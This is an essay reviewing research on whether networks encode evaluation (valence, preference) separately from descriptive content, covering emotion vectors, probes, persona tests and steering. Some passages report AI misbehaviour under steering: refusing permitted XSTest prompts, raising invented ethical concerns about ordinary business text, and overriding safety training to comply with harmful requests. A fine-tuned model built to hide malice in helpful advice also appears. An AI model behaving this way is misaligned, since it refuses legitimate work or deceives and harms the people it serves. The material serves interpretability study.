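In a second version of the prompt, a user cheerfully writes that their pain has gone after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and asks for help getting more. At the digit, the early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses. In later layers, the reading for "terrified" was higher for 8,000 mg, and the gap was still pronounced just before the model's reply. Both messages contain the same cheerful and gloomy words, so the model must have combined the number with learned information about the drug.

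In a similar test, a user says that their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the late layers, the "happy" reading differed between the two versions throughout the party description, while the early layers showed little difference.

These results are better evidence of evaluation than the correlation with human ratings, because the same words receive different readings. However, the researchers report the dose results for individual emotions such as "terrified", not for the valence component. An overdose is also dangerous, so the "terrified" reading could rise because the network represents danger, which usually accompanies badness, even if the network does not represent badness itself.

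### How much comes from the words alone?

Sofroniew and colleagues say they do not find the geometry of their emotion vectors particularly surprising. They expected that a simple embedding model, which turns text into vectors, might produce a similar structure from the stories or even from the emotion words themselves, and they treat the result as a sanity check.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated 205,200 new stories to the same design and repeated the analysis on the 27-billion-parameter base model of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The first component correlated at 0.72 with human valence ratings. Because only 45 emotions had ratings, the 95% interval is wide (0.54 to 0.85), and the correlation is not distinguishably lower than Claude's 0.81.

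Hollowell then repeated the test without using the network's layers, taking only the embedding table, which holds the starting list of numbers for each token. Averaging these lists over the words of each story, with the same cleaning, gave a correlation of 0.48. A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), covered six versions of Gemma 2. The correlations were 0.48 to 0.51 for the embedding tables and 0.71 to 0.78 for activations two-thirds of the way through the network.

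So the Anthropic researchers' suspicion was about half right. Judging by the squared correlations, the embeddings account for roughly a quarter of the variation in the valence ratings, and the full network accounts for half or more. For arousal, the correlation was at most 0.18 in the embedding tables but 0.36 to 0.67 deeper in the models, so the layers must build most of the arousal representation. Even the embedding result for valence depends on cleaning in the four smaller models, where the correlation was below 0.08 beforehand.

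The valence component appears in the base models, so it can't be a by-product of training a model to be a pleasant assistant. Instruction tuning barely changed the correlation.

### Other open models and ordinary words

The finding also extends to two smaller, later instruction-tuned models from other developers. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used only nine stories per emotion and obtained valence correlations of 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B. Both figures come from the best layer in each model, so they are somewhat inflated.

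The other layers complicate the idea of a single direction. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked at layer 16 of 42 and collapsed around layer 18. In Apertus-8B, it was near zero for the first half of the network and passed 0.60 at layer 21 of 32. The valence direction also changed from layer to layer. On stories Apertus-8B had generated itself, no two layers' directions had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.49. The overall arrangement of emotions in Gemma-4-E4B stayed much the same through the collapse, so the valence information may still have been present without being the largest difference between emotions. A researcher who takes a direction from one layer and applies it at another could easily miss that information.

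In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested on a large scale whether a direction found from emotions works for other words. They built vectors for 27 emotions from labelled online comments by subtracting the average activation for neutral comments. They then asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal. Regressing these ratings on the vectors' main components gave one direction for each scale, and they made the two directions orthogonal.

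In Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted positions had a correlation of 0.97 with the valence ratings, but this is weak evidence because a regression with several components can fit 27 points closely. A more informative test projected the model's activations for 44,728 English words onto the valence direction. The projections had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of the words, while the correlation for arousal was only 0.23. A direction fitted to a few dozen emotions therefore accounts for about half of the variation in how pleasant people find English words. This is good evidence for a widely shared valence direction, but each word has only one rating, so descriptive properties that go with pleasantness could still explain part of the correlation.

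Steering gives some support to the claim that the direction is evaluative. On neutral prompts, the strongest steering along it in Llama raised the output's valence by 0.75 points on a five-point scale, and the strongest steering the other way lowered it by 0.73. Both also raised arousal, by 0.49 and 0.22 points. However, on prompts designed to test refusal, negative steering of that strength made 84% to 94% of outputs abnormal, so the smaller effects of weaker steering are more trustworthy.

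A direction that predicts valence well may still matter little to the model. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) wrote roughly 50 passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the activations in each category, and took the first component of the nine averages. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this direction ranked a random positive Treebank sentence above a random negative one 77% of the time, while a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences reached 83%. Removing the direction at every layer lowered Llama's accuracy on the same task by only 5.5 points, compared with 37.2 points in Qwen3-8B, which fell to chance. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points. Llama may encode sentiment in several places, as Jiang's small networks did with bracket depth, or it may mostly use some other direction.

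### Do models process bad news earlier than good news?

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Negative Before Positive* that a network handles good and bad differently, contrary to what a single scale from bad to good suggests. The experiment used 100 sets of three prompts. In one set, the user has just been accepted to a dream PhD programme, been rejected by it, or received an email about it.

Venkatesh ran a model on the neutral prompt and replaced its activations at one layer with those from the good or bad version. The score measured the model's tendency to reply with words such as "congratulations" over words such as "sorry" and "noted". Activations from both versions go into the same neutral prompt, so a difference between their effects can't come from the topic. In three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, good news typically had its largest effect 53% to 66% of the way through the layers,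 and bad news 14% to 27% of the way through.

The same prompts also show that the models' replies clearly depend on more than the topic. Without any replacement, the good version raised the score and the bad version lowered it in 69%, 80% and 85% of the sets, depending on the model. Venkatesh compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, but chance would be only 25% if the two changes were independent and each was equally likely to go up or down.

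The evidence for the claim about depth is much weaker. Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in score, but doesn't specify whether this means the largest change regardless of sign. Bad news lowers the score, so if the changes kept their signs, the "maximum" for bad news would be the layer where the replacement lowered the score least. In the steering tests, the good-news direction made 92% to 100% of neutral prompts more positive, but the bad-news direction had weak effects in two models and the opposite of the intended effect in the third.

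Hollowell found a different order in Gemma 2 by checking how highly each emotion vector ranked its own word among 256,000 possible tokens. In the four smaller models, positive words had median ranks of 1,000 to 1,900 after the first layer, and negative words 6,700 to 11,300. By the final layer, the negative words ranked higher. This method measures when a word becomes readable, not which layer causes the output, so the result does not refute Venkatesh. But it also does not support a general rule that negative comes first.

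Even if the rule held, it would not exclude a shared direction. Layers add to the same residual stream, so an early layer could push "rejected" towards the negative end of v and a later one could push "accepted" towards the positive end. Venkatesh suggests that the timing might differ because words like "rejected" and "failed" are distinctive enough to recognise without much context.

### What the evidence supports

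Of the four claims about separability, these studies establish that evaluation is decodable, at least for sentiment and emotion. They also give strong but incomplete evidence that it can be read from one direction per layer, even for items not used to fit that direction. The best evidence for this is the results on 44,728 words and the transfer from template reviews to real ones, though with a correlation of 0.71, other directions could also encode much of the evaluation.

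None of the studies tests the additive claim, although two have nearly the right materials. The emotion stories cross 171 emotions with 100 topics, and Venkatesh's prompts cross 100 situations with three outcomes. A researcher could use either set to measure how much of the variation is specific to particular combinations, such as fear at a wedding. The emotion vectors are averages over topics, so they don't show this variation.

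The researchers changed evaluative output by swapping, ablating and steering, and Sofroniew and colleagues also shifted which activities Claude says it prefers. Causal separability would also require that the edited model can still say what the film, drug or job was, but they did not test this. The closest check was of general ability: Sun and colleagues found that gentle steering left accuracy on mathematics problems within 1% of its usual level.

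Pushing Llama towards negative valence also raised its refusal rate on XSTest from 8% to 55%, though the effect was less consistent on other tests. The researchers suggest that words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie towards the negative end of the valence direction, so steering makes the model more likely to produce them. If so, the model may refuse more often without representing the requests as any more harmful.

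## Does the signal follow the evaluation or the thing evaluated?

A valence direction could match people's ratings of English words partly because it tracks descriptive properties. Researchers can test how much such properties alone explain by training a vision network only to recognise objects, then checking how well its activations predict what people like.

### How well content predicts what people like

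Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, examined 180 vision networks that had no explicit training in predicting feelings. They used OASIS, a set of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes that hundreds of people had rated for beauty, valence and arousal. For each layer of each network they fitted a ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and offset b that minimise

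Σ(y_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ|w|².

Here y_i is the average rating of image i, and h_i is the network's activation for it. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the regression to fit arbitrary ratings using its thousands of dimensions. Each prediction came from a regression fitted to the other 899 images.

In the 72 networks trained to recognise objects, predictions from the best layer had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.746 for beauty, 0.688 for arousal and 0.663 for valence. After allowing for noise in the ratings, the predictions explained 57%, 51% and 45% of the variance. The predictions of beauty were closer to the group's average than 74% of individual raters were, compared with only 17% for valence. Every network predicted the ratings better after training than with random weights, and the best layers were usually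 close to the output. Networks trained on images without category labels did just as well as those trained with labels.

An earlier paper by an overlapping team calls the reasoning behind such experiments "representational sufficiency". If a linear regression on a network's activations predicts how beautiful people find an image, then a weighted sum of similar features would be enough for the brain to produce the judgment. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, found that 18 networks trained on images alone accounted on average for 61% of the explainable variance in beauty, and the best for 75%. Machine-written captions of the same photographs accounted for 39% in the main experiment and 60% with the best combination of captioner and language model.

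CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, reached 80.5% to 87%. But Conwell, Graham and colleagues point out that captions such as "a picture of a beautiful sunset" contain evaluations, which may have raised its score.

Representational sufficiency concerns what human judgments require, and doesn't imply that the networks make judgments of their own. The regression's weights came from human ratings, as the probe's did in the toy network with the wasp, the holiday and the bread. The regression could therefore reach a correlation of about 0.7 on new items even if the networks had no separate record of value. The valence direction reached 0.71 on English words, which was a harder test because the direction had been fitted to emotions.

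The regressions also transferred poorly between kinds of image, whereas a general beauty direction should transfer well. On a second collection of pictures, faces were the easiest category to predict, with an average correlation of 0.88. But when a regression was fitted to those faces, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.06 with ratings across the OASIS categories. A regression fitted to landscapes did better, at 0.31. The visual features that make a face beautiful seem to differ from those that make a landscape beautiful, and the regressions were largely picking up those features.

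Testing a network on only one kind of thing does not settle whether its signal follows the evaluation or the thing evaluated. *SpiderNets* (Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues, 2025) adapted vision networks to predict how much fear 313 spider-related images caused in people afraid of spiders. On new images and new raters, the best network accounted for 61% of the variance, and averaging several versions of it raised this to 66%. The networks can't have done this by assigning one value to "spider", but they could have used size, closeness or other visible details that make some spiders more frightening than others.

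### Giving a neutral pattern a value

If something's value changes while its content stays the same, the content cannot explain the change. Leem, Keil and colleagues (2026) produced such a change in *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks* by imitating Pavlov's experiments. They started with VGG-16, an object-recognition network. According to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, units in every layer of VGG-16 already respond selectively to emotional images, although the network learned only to recognise objects. The same network with random weights had no such units.

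Leem and colleagues froze VGG-16's weights and added a trainable valence module, which receives the network's final features and, through a shortcut, some of its early ones. They trained the module to rate pictures from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). Its ratings were only moderately accurate, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.44 on two sets of test images.

They then showed the network striped patterns next to emotional photographs and trained it to predict the photograph's rating. Stripes at 45 degrees always appeared next to unpleasant photographs, and stripes at 135 degrees next to pleasant ones. Before this training, the network rated the two patterns 5.37 and 5.48 when they appeared alone. Afterwards it rated them 2.31 and 8.01. The patterns also kept much of their new value in parts of the image where they had never appeared during training. When the researchers randomised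 the photographs' ratings, the patterns did not acquire values.

VGG-16's weights were frozen, so the recognition features did not change. The experiment shows that a network can be built in which value changes while recognition stays the same, but this separation came from the design.

The trainable layers did change. A classifier that could distinguish the two orientations in these layers with 100% accuracy before conditioning performed at chance on the same layers afterwards. Leem and colleagues conclude that an emotional code had effectively overwritten the orientation, but this is too strong. The network rates one pattern at 2.31 and the other at 8.01, and it computes these ratings from its last trainable layer, so that layer must still distinguish the patterns. The old classifier's failure shows that the code for orientation moved, and a newly fitted classifier might have recovered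 the orientation.

### A vector fitted to what a model chooses

For language models, the most direct attempt to separate evaluation from content is the study by Gilg and colleagues. They began with a model's choices instead of human ratings. They assembled 6,000 tasks from five sources, including real ChatGPT queries, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and repeatedly offered a model two tasks and let it choose which to complete. From the choices they estimated a utility μ for every task, using the rule

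P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have equal utilities, the model should choose each half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the model should choose A about 84% of the time.

Next they showed the model one task at a time, with no choice to make, and recorded its activations around the end of the user's message. They used ridge regression to predict the utilities from these activations, which gave the preference vector. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

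A probe could achieve this by learning, for example, that the model likes fiction and dislikes harmful requests. So the researchers divided the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out. The correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. A baseline using an 8-billion-parameter text encoder did worse than the probe in both models, and the gap was wider on left-out topics.

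An earlier write-up of the project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, shows roughly how well descriptive content alone can predict preferences. On left-out topics, probes had a correlation of 0.82 in the chat version of Gemma, 0.63 in the base model and 0.35 with a small text encoder. After a reader objected that this encoder was too weak, the researchers tried a large one, which nearly matched the base model. Judging by the squared correlations, content may account for about 40% of the variation in preferences across topics, compared with 67% for the chat model's activations. The difference could also arise if post-training teaches a model to gather more information about a task at the end of the user's message, which would help a descriptive probe too.

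Gilg and colleagues also removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe predicted utilities almost as well as before on familiar topics, but its performance collapsed on left-out topics. This suggests that many directions carry information about which kinds of task the model prefers, while the information that generalises to new topics is concentrated in one. The result is good evidence that the preference vector does not just encode a list of liked and disliked topics. It could still encode descriptive properties that apply across topics, such as how harmful or tedious a task is.

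### The same tasks under different personas

The decisive test keeps the requests fixed and changes what the model prefers. The researchers took about 500 harmful requests and wrote a similar but benign version of each. They then added a persona prompt telling the model that it is Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. Under this prompt, harmful requests should still score lower than benign ones if the preference vector encodes harmfulness or some other property of the request, but higher if it encodes how much the model currently favours the request.

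Under Gemma's default persona, the Assistant, harmful items scored much lower than benign ones. The gap was −4.52, measured as the difference in averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Under the evil persona, the gap was +1.15, meaning harmful items scored higher. The text encoder also received the persona prompt, and its gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative.

The reversed gap is only about a quarter of the size of the original. Part of the shift may also have a descriptive explanation, because the encoder lost 69% of its gap under the same prompt. If the preference vector had lost the same share, its gap would have been about −1.4. The encoder's loss does not explain the remaining movement from −1.4 to +1.15.

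The reversal was also less general than the headline figures suggest. It appeared only when the researchers read Gemma's activations at the end of a reply they had supplied. At the end of the user's message, the gap in Gemma narrowed but did not reverse. In Qwen, it did not reverse at either position. At the end of the user's message, the text encoder even separated harmful from benign requests better than the preference vector did.

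The reversal may be small partly because Gemma adopts the evil persona only weakly. Across all 6,000 tasks, the persona's preferences had only a weak negative correlation with the Assistant's, no stronger than −0.15. When asked what makes a meaningful life, Gemma with the evil prompt declined to play the role. The small reversal in the score could therefore accurately reflect the persona's preferences.

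Other reversals were more complete. True claims normally score higher than false ones on the vector, but telling Gemma to be a compulsive liar changed the gap, measured at the end of the user's message, from +1.9 to −1.84. In Qwen, prompts to be a Democrat or a Republican reversed the scores of political statements.

The vector matches behaviour more closely when the change in preference is smaller. In the earlier write-up, the researchers told Gemma either that it adores cheese or that it hates cheese, and did the same for cats, gardening and five other subjects. For tasks about the subject mentioned, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often Gemma chose the task.

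A probe could pass that test by combining the word "adore" with the word "cheese". In a harder version, Gemma was told that it loves cheese but finds mathematics tedious, or the reverse, and the tasks were ones such as a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt did not specify which preference should matter more, so the probe had to match the trade-off in Gemma's choices. The correlation was still 0.88.

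The subtlest test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example from "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" to a sentence calling them painfully dull. Of 50 tasks, the one related to the changed sentence had the largest difference in score between the two versions in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

### Does one vector serve every persona?

If the vector encodes favour in general, a probe fitted on one persona should also predict what another prefers. Gilg and colleagues tested this in Gemma with the Assistant and six prompted personas: the evil one, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a slacker, a contrarian and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences.

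A probe is bound to have some success across two personas that like similar things. The mathematician's and strategist's utilities correlate at 0.51, so a probe that always gave the mathematician's preferences, whichever persona the model was playing, would score 0.51 on the strategist. The probes beat the corresponding baseline in all 42 pairings, so their predictions changed with the persona.

However, the probes responded only partly to the change of persona. Excluding the Assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the persona the model was playing, and 0.67 with those of the persona used to fit the probe. So when the model plays the strategist, a probe fitted on the mathematician still reflects the mathematician's tastes more than the strategist's. The signal partly follows the current evaluation, but much of it still depends on the task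 itself. Fitting probes on several personas at once reduced this problem. With the number of training tasks held at 2,000, using four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

Personas created by further training gave mixed results. The researchers tested a probe from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B chat model on eleven versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to have particular characters. The probe beat the baseline on all eleven. One version was trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. Its preferences correlated at −0.14 with the ordinary model's, but the probe's predictions correlated at 0.25 with the malicious version's preferences. The probe results use the best layer for each character, which overstates the probe's performance.

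But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be sadistic, the probes did not transfer between the default and sadistic models. The default model's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadistic model's preferences, and the sadistic model's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the default model's. On their own models, the two probes had correlations of 0.94 and 0.71 respectively, so both sets of preferences were decodable. Fine-tuning seems to have given the sadistic model a partly different way of encoding preferences.

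### Steering the choice

To test whether the vector influences choices, the researchers added it to Gemma's activations at the tokens of task A and subtracted it at the tokens of task B, using 150 pairs of tasks at layer 23 of 62. As they raised the steering strength from strongly negative to strongly positive, the probability that Gemma chose task A rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Even at the greatest strength, the added vector was only 6% of the typical length of an activation, and the text stayed mostly coherent. The researchers chose this range after seeing some of the results, so the exact endpoints are less certain, but the effect is too large for that to matter much. Steering only one of the two tasks moved the probability by about 0.50.

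The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. The earlier write-up used a probe from layer 31, where preferences are easiest to read, and steering with it moved choices by only about 17 percentage points. In the later study, steering worked best between layers 17 and 26 and had little effect after layer 35.

A second experiment suggests why. Gemma was shown the same two tasks in the opposite order, and its activations at the end of the user's message were copied into the original run. Copying them at layers up to 24 had almost no effect, but copying them at layers 28 to 34 flipped more than half of Gemma's choices. Gemma apparently evaluates the tasks at their own tokens first and then stores a choice at the end of the message, where later layers read it. By layer 35 the choice has already been used, so changing the preference there no longer affects the answer, even though a probe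 can still decode it.

The effect of steering depended on the persona. On open-ended questions, steering Gemma in the positive direction under the evil prompt raised its rated evilness from 3.14 to 4.9. Steering the Assistant in the same way left its evilness at the bottom of the scale. So the vector seems to strengthen whatever the current persona favours, rather than add evil content as a direction for the topic of cruelty might. Strong steering can also override safety training, as it raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

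Negative results in Qwen limit the causal claim. The vector predicted preferences better in Qwen than in Gemma but hardly steered them. The largest shift at the usual strength was 0.06, against 0.94 in Gemma, and steering up to 40 times harder did not produce a consistent increase. This was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also routes each token through a small selection of its subnetworks, and steering along a single direction tends to work less well in such models.

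The other negative result is that removing the vector from Gemma left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, so the model doesn't need it. Other directions may carry enough of the information to preserve the choices. But removing a random direction, as a control, changed 4% to 25% of choices. This is puzzling because one random direction in a 5,376-dimensional space should carry very little that the model uses.

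### Rival readings

Gilg and colleagues argue convincingly that the vector encodes what Gemma favours, rather than making it comply with its persona prompt. When they offered the evil persona one harmful task and one benign task, steering could make it choose the benign one, against its instructions. The vector also came from a model with no persona prompt, and steering along it strongly affects the Assistant, which has no persona prompt to obey. Moving the evil prompt to an earlier message barely weakened the effect. The probability of choosing the steered task still ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 when the prompt and tasks were in the same message.

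A reader of the earlier write-up suggested that the probe might detect which text is likely to come next, since a model choosing a task is also predicting what it will write about. The researchers replied that the probe reads each task on its own, with no alternative present. This answers the objection to the probe, but steering might still work by making one task more prominent than the other. The researchers concede that they have not ruled out every explanation based on prominence.

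Another of their experiments makes that explanation less likely. They took long prompts about ordinary business matters, with no ethical problem, and pushed the activations for one passage in the negative direction. Gemma then raised invented ethical concerns 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered a different, neutral passage. If the steering only made the passage less prominent, it should not have caused Gemma to find fault with it.

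A descriptive reading of the whole conversation is harder to rule out. "This character would enjoy this task" is a fact about the text, just as "people like ice cream" is, and it changes when the persona changes. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed. The text encoder is only a partial control, because it may be worse than Gemma at inferring what a character would want. The steering results are better evidence, since they show that the information affects Gemma's behavior. Without successful steering in Qwen, the descriptive reading remains possible there.

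Making the good outcome arbitrary also weakens the link between content and value. In *The Value Axis* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to revise a paragraph to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and was told after each attempt whether it had succeeded. Only this feedback made a dash good or bad. *The Value Axis* used these conversations to build a direction for whether the model is on the right track. The direction also distinguished correct code from buggy code, and steering along it changed the model's confidence in other domains. It therefore probably doesn't just encode dashes or other content from the original task, but being on the right track is a narrower kind of value than being pleasant or preferred.

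Even if the preference vector is evaluative, the evaluation may belong to a character the model is playing. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes testing this by steering a model towards different personas and checking whether a supposed sign of valence changes to suit them. For example, the paper counts it as evidence of role-play if a positive response to abstract debate grows stronger when researchers steer the model towards a philosopher and weaker when they steer it towards an estate agent.

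Gilg and colleagues changed personas mainly with prompts, but their results support the same conclusion. The vector is sensitive to persona, which suggests both that it is evaluative and that the preferences are the character's. The mechanism may still belong to the network, because the same vector steers the choices of every prompted persona they tried in Gemma.

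## How much does evaluation overlap with descriptive meaning?

A direction that tracks how good things are can also partly track descriptive properties such as softness. Some overlap is likely in any network that learns from human text, because people's judgments of words mix evaluation with description.

### Evaluation in human ratings

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues used a method called the semantic differential, in which people rate words on scales between opposite adjectives, such as warm–cold, soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. Ratings on dozens of scales depended largely on three underlying dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Psychologists later found much the same three dimensions in many countries. *Predicting Lexical Norms*, which compares ways of estimating such ratings from other data, equates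 them with valence, dominance and arousal.

The scales can collapse in this way only because they correlate. For instance, people tend to call the same things soft and kind, or strong and big. A word's rating for goodness therefore carries information about its ratings on other scales, including some descriptive ones.

Osgood's three dimensions do not capture what a thing is, because his result is about a word's descriptive associations, which are only part of concept identity. A kitten and a bunch of flowers might score similarly on all three dimensions, but nobody would confuse them. *Predicting Lexical Norms* quotes a textbook's remark that it is better to know that cats meow and have whiskers than to know their potency and evaluation.

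### The same pattern in activations

Kozlowski and Boutyline compared a modern version of Osgood's survey with the activations of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. In the survey, 1,750 Americans rated 360 words, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. For the models, the researchers averaged each word's activations over four prompts, such as a request to define the word. They did the same for ten pairs of opposites per scale, and took the average difference as the scale's axis:

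axis = (1/10) Σ (p_i − n_i),

where p_i and n_i are the vectors for the positive and negative word in pair i.

On all 32 scales, the words' positions along the axis correlated with the human ratings. The weakest correlation was a little above 0.3 and the strongest was above 0.8. The two models did about equally well.

When people's ratings on two scales were positively correlated, the two axes also tended to have a positive cosine similarity. This is stronger evidence of overlap than a correlation between the words' positions, which could occur even along orthogonal axes if many of the 360 words named things that are both soft and beautiful.

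The first three principal components of the 32 axes accounted for over 45% of the variance in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model. If the axes were orthogonal, any three components would account for 3/32, or 9.4%. The first component corresponded closely to evaluation in both the models and the survey. The models' second and third components did not individually match the survey's, but the first three together spanned a similar space in both.

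The first component can hold a large share of the variance even when no two axes are close to parallel. If every pair of the 32 axes had cosine similarity ρ, that share would be (1 + 31ρ)/32, which is 13% at ρ = 0.1 and 32% at ρ = 0.3.

Several of the scales are also evaluative themselves, so the shares overstate how much evaluation overlaps with description. Good–bad and beautiful–ugly, for example, would overlap even if evaluation were at right angles to every descriptive property. Pairs such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard are more informative, and Kozlowski and Boutyline tested whether the overlap in such pairs affects a model's answers.

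### Steering a piano

They asked the model whether it associates "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", began the answer for it, and recorded the probability of each word coming next. Then they repeated the prompt while steering "piano" towards beautiful. If w is the activation, ‖w‖ its length and f the beautiful–ugly axis scaled to length one, the edit is

w′ = w + 0.33‖w‖f.

The steering vector is a third as long as the activation itself. The researchers applied it only at the two places where "piano" appears in the prompt, not where the model produces its answer. The steering must therefore work by changing how the model represents the piano, rather than by directly forcing out the word "soft".

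The resulting change in the probability of "soft" is the spillover. Kozlowski and Boutyline measured it for all 360 words and all pairs of axes, steering in both directions. Steering a word towards "beautiful" tended to raise the probability of "soft", and the spillover between two axes generally grew with their cosine similarity.

Geometry predicts this pattern. As in the ice cream example, shifting an activation along one direction also shifts it along any overlapping direction, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two. If later layers use position along the soft–hard axis to determine softness, they will represent the piano as softer.

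But later layers could instead read softness along a direction that corrects for beauty, much as logistic regression adjusts its direction to cancel out a correlated property. The spillover suggests that the models do not fully correct for beauty.

The overlap could also come from the words used to build the axis. If some of the ten words for "beautiful" also connote softness, as "delicate" would, the axis itself contains some softness and steering adds it directly. One could check by removing the soft–hard part from the beautiful–ugly axis and steering with what is left. If the piano still became softer, the model would be inferring softness from beauty.

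Spillover was much weaker in the 70B model, but steering also had about a tenth of its usual effect on the scale it was meant to change. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the weaker spillover mostly reflects the larger model's resistance to steering in general, not greater separation between the properties. This is reasonable, since spillover should be measured relative to the intended effect, and both shrank. The smaller share of variance in the first three components is better evidence that the 70B model's axes overlap less, although the researchers read the two models at different relative depths.

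Measuring spillover by changes in probability can also hide it. In Qwen3 1.7B, many pairs of axes seemed to have almost no spillover only because the model's answers were already close to certain. Doubling a probability of 0.01, for example, moves it by just one percentage point. The cluster of effects near zero disappeared when spillover was measured in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

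### Overlap before the first layer

Some of the overlap is present before a model processes any context. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, ran a similar analysis on the embedding tables of three Gemma 3 models, using 301 words and 28 scales. Correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Many pairs of axes had cosine similarities below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. In the 12B model, the cosine similarities between axes correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the corresponding scales in the survey.

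The researchers edited words' embeddings. Shifting the embedding of "winter" toward "beautiful", for example, also made the model more inclined to call winter kind instead of cruel. In the 1B model, this spillover averaged about 10 percentage points between the most closely aligned axes. A token's embedding is the same in every text, so prompts can't have created this overlap.

The strength of the edits was chosen from preliminary tests, in which edits this strong left the words' definitions intact. The model could apparently still define "winter" after the edit that made it treat winter as kinder. This suggests that a moderate evaluative edit changes a word's associations before it changes what the word refers to, though concept identity was not tested systematically.

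*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) sorted the embeddings of all 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa, an older language network, into 200 clusters by distance, without choosing any axes in advance. It then tested whether each cluster's valence ratings differed from those of a random sample. The ratings differed in 27 clusters. In one, which includes "horrible" and "disgusting", 79% of the rated words scored below 4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 18% of rated words overall. "Fantastic" and "amazing" fell in a different cluster.

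Valence did not always decide the grouping. "Sadness", "anxiety" and "excitement" shared a cluster, presumably because all three are emotions. Grindrod and Grindrod also warn that a cluster with unusual ratings may have formed around a correlated property. For example, one cluster with unusual taboo ratings consisted of medical terms. Their results are consistent with Hollowell's finding that Gemma 2's embedding tables contain part of the valence signal, but they do not show that valence has its own direction there.

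### Thick concepts

Beauty and softness tend to go together, but nothing in the meaning of "soft" requires beauty. In words such as "cruel" and "generous", evaluation is harder to separate from description. Philosophers call the concepts these words express thick because they seem to combine the two (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thick Ethical Concepts*). "Good" and "bad" are thin because they evaluate while describing very little. Calling an act selfish normally condemns it, but a bad act is selfish only if it involves putting oneself ahead of others.

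Many words have a valence without being thick. Baumgartner (2022), in *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, calls words such as "sunny" and "homeless" value-associated. Most people think homelessness is undesirable, but describing someone as homeless doesn't condemn them. "Wasp" and "cancer" seem to belong in this group, so it is easy to imagine a network storing their badness separately from their descriptive meaning. Philosophers disagree about whether even a person could separate the two for a thick word like "cruel".

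Separabilists believe that a thick concept has distinct descriptive and evaluative parts. Stephan Burton, for example, analyses "selfish" as roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The view is attractive partly because of pairs like "courageous" and "reckless". Both describe a willingness to take risks, but the first is praise and the second is criticism (Willemsen and Reuter, 2021, *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*). People can also accept a word's description but reject its evaluation, as when someone agrees that an act others would call lewd is an overt sexual display, but sees nothing wrong with it.

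The best-known argument against separating evaluation from description comes from the philosopher John McDowell. If "cruel" consisted of disapproval plus a neutral description that fits all and only cruel acts, an outsider who didn't understand why people object to cruelty could learn the description and correctly classify new cases. McDowell thinks this is impossible. Mocking a child and abandoning a dog can both be cruel, and it is hard to say what they have in common without relying on the idea of cruelty. Inseparabilists conclude that such concepts can't be divided into a description and an evaluation.

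The argument works only against the view that the neutral description alone determines which acts count as selfish. It doesn't affect Burton's analysis, in which whether an act of putting oneself first is selfish depends partly on whether it is bad. An outsider who had only the description would therefore misclassify some acts, even though the description and the evaluation are distinct.

These views about meaning suggest different patterns in a network's geometry, though none of them strictly implies anything about it. If thick concepts are separable, the activation for "courageous" might be the sum of a risk-taking part and a good part, and "reckless" the sum of the same risk-taking part and a bad part. "Thrifty" and "stingy" would likewise share a part for spending little and differ in the evaluative part. The shift from "reckless" to "courageous" would then be parallel to the shift from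 "stingy" to "thrifty", with both along a general evaluative direction. Removing that direction from the activation for "cruel" would leave a usable description, perhaps "deliberately causes suffering".

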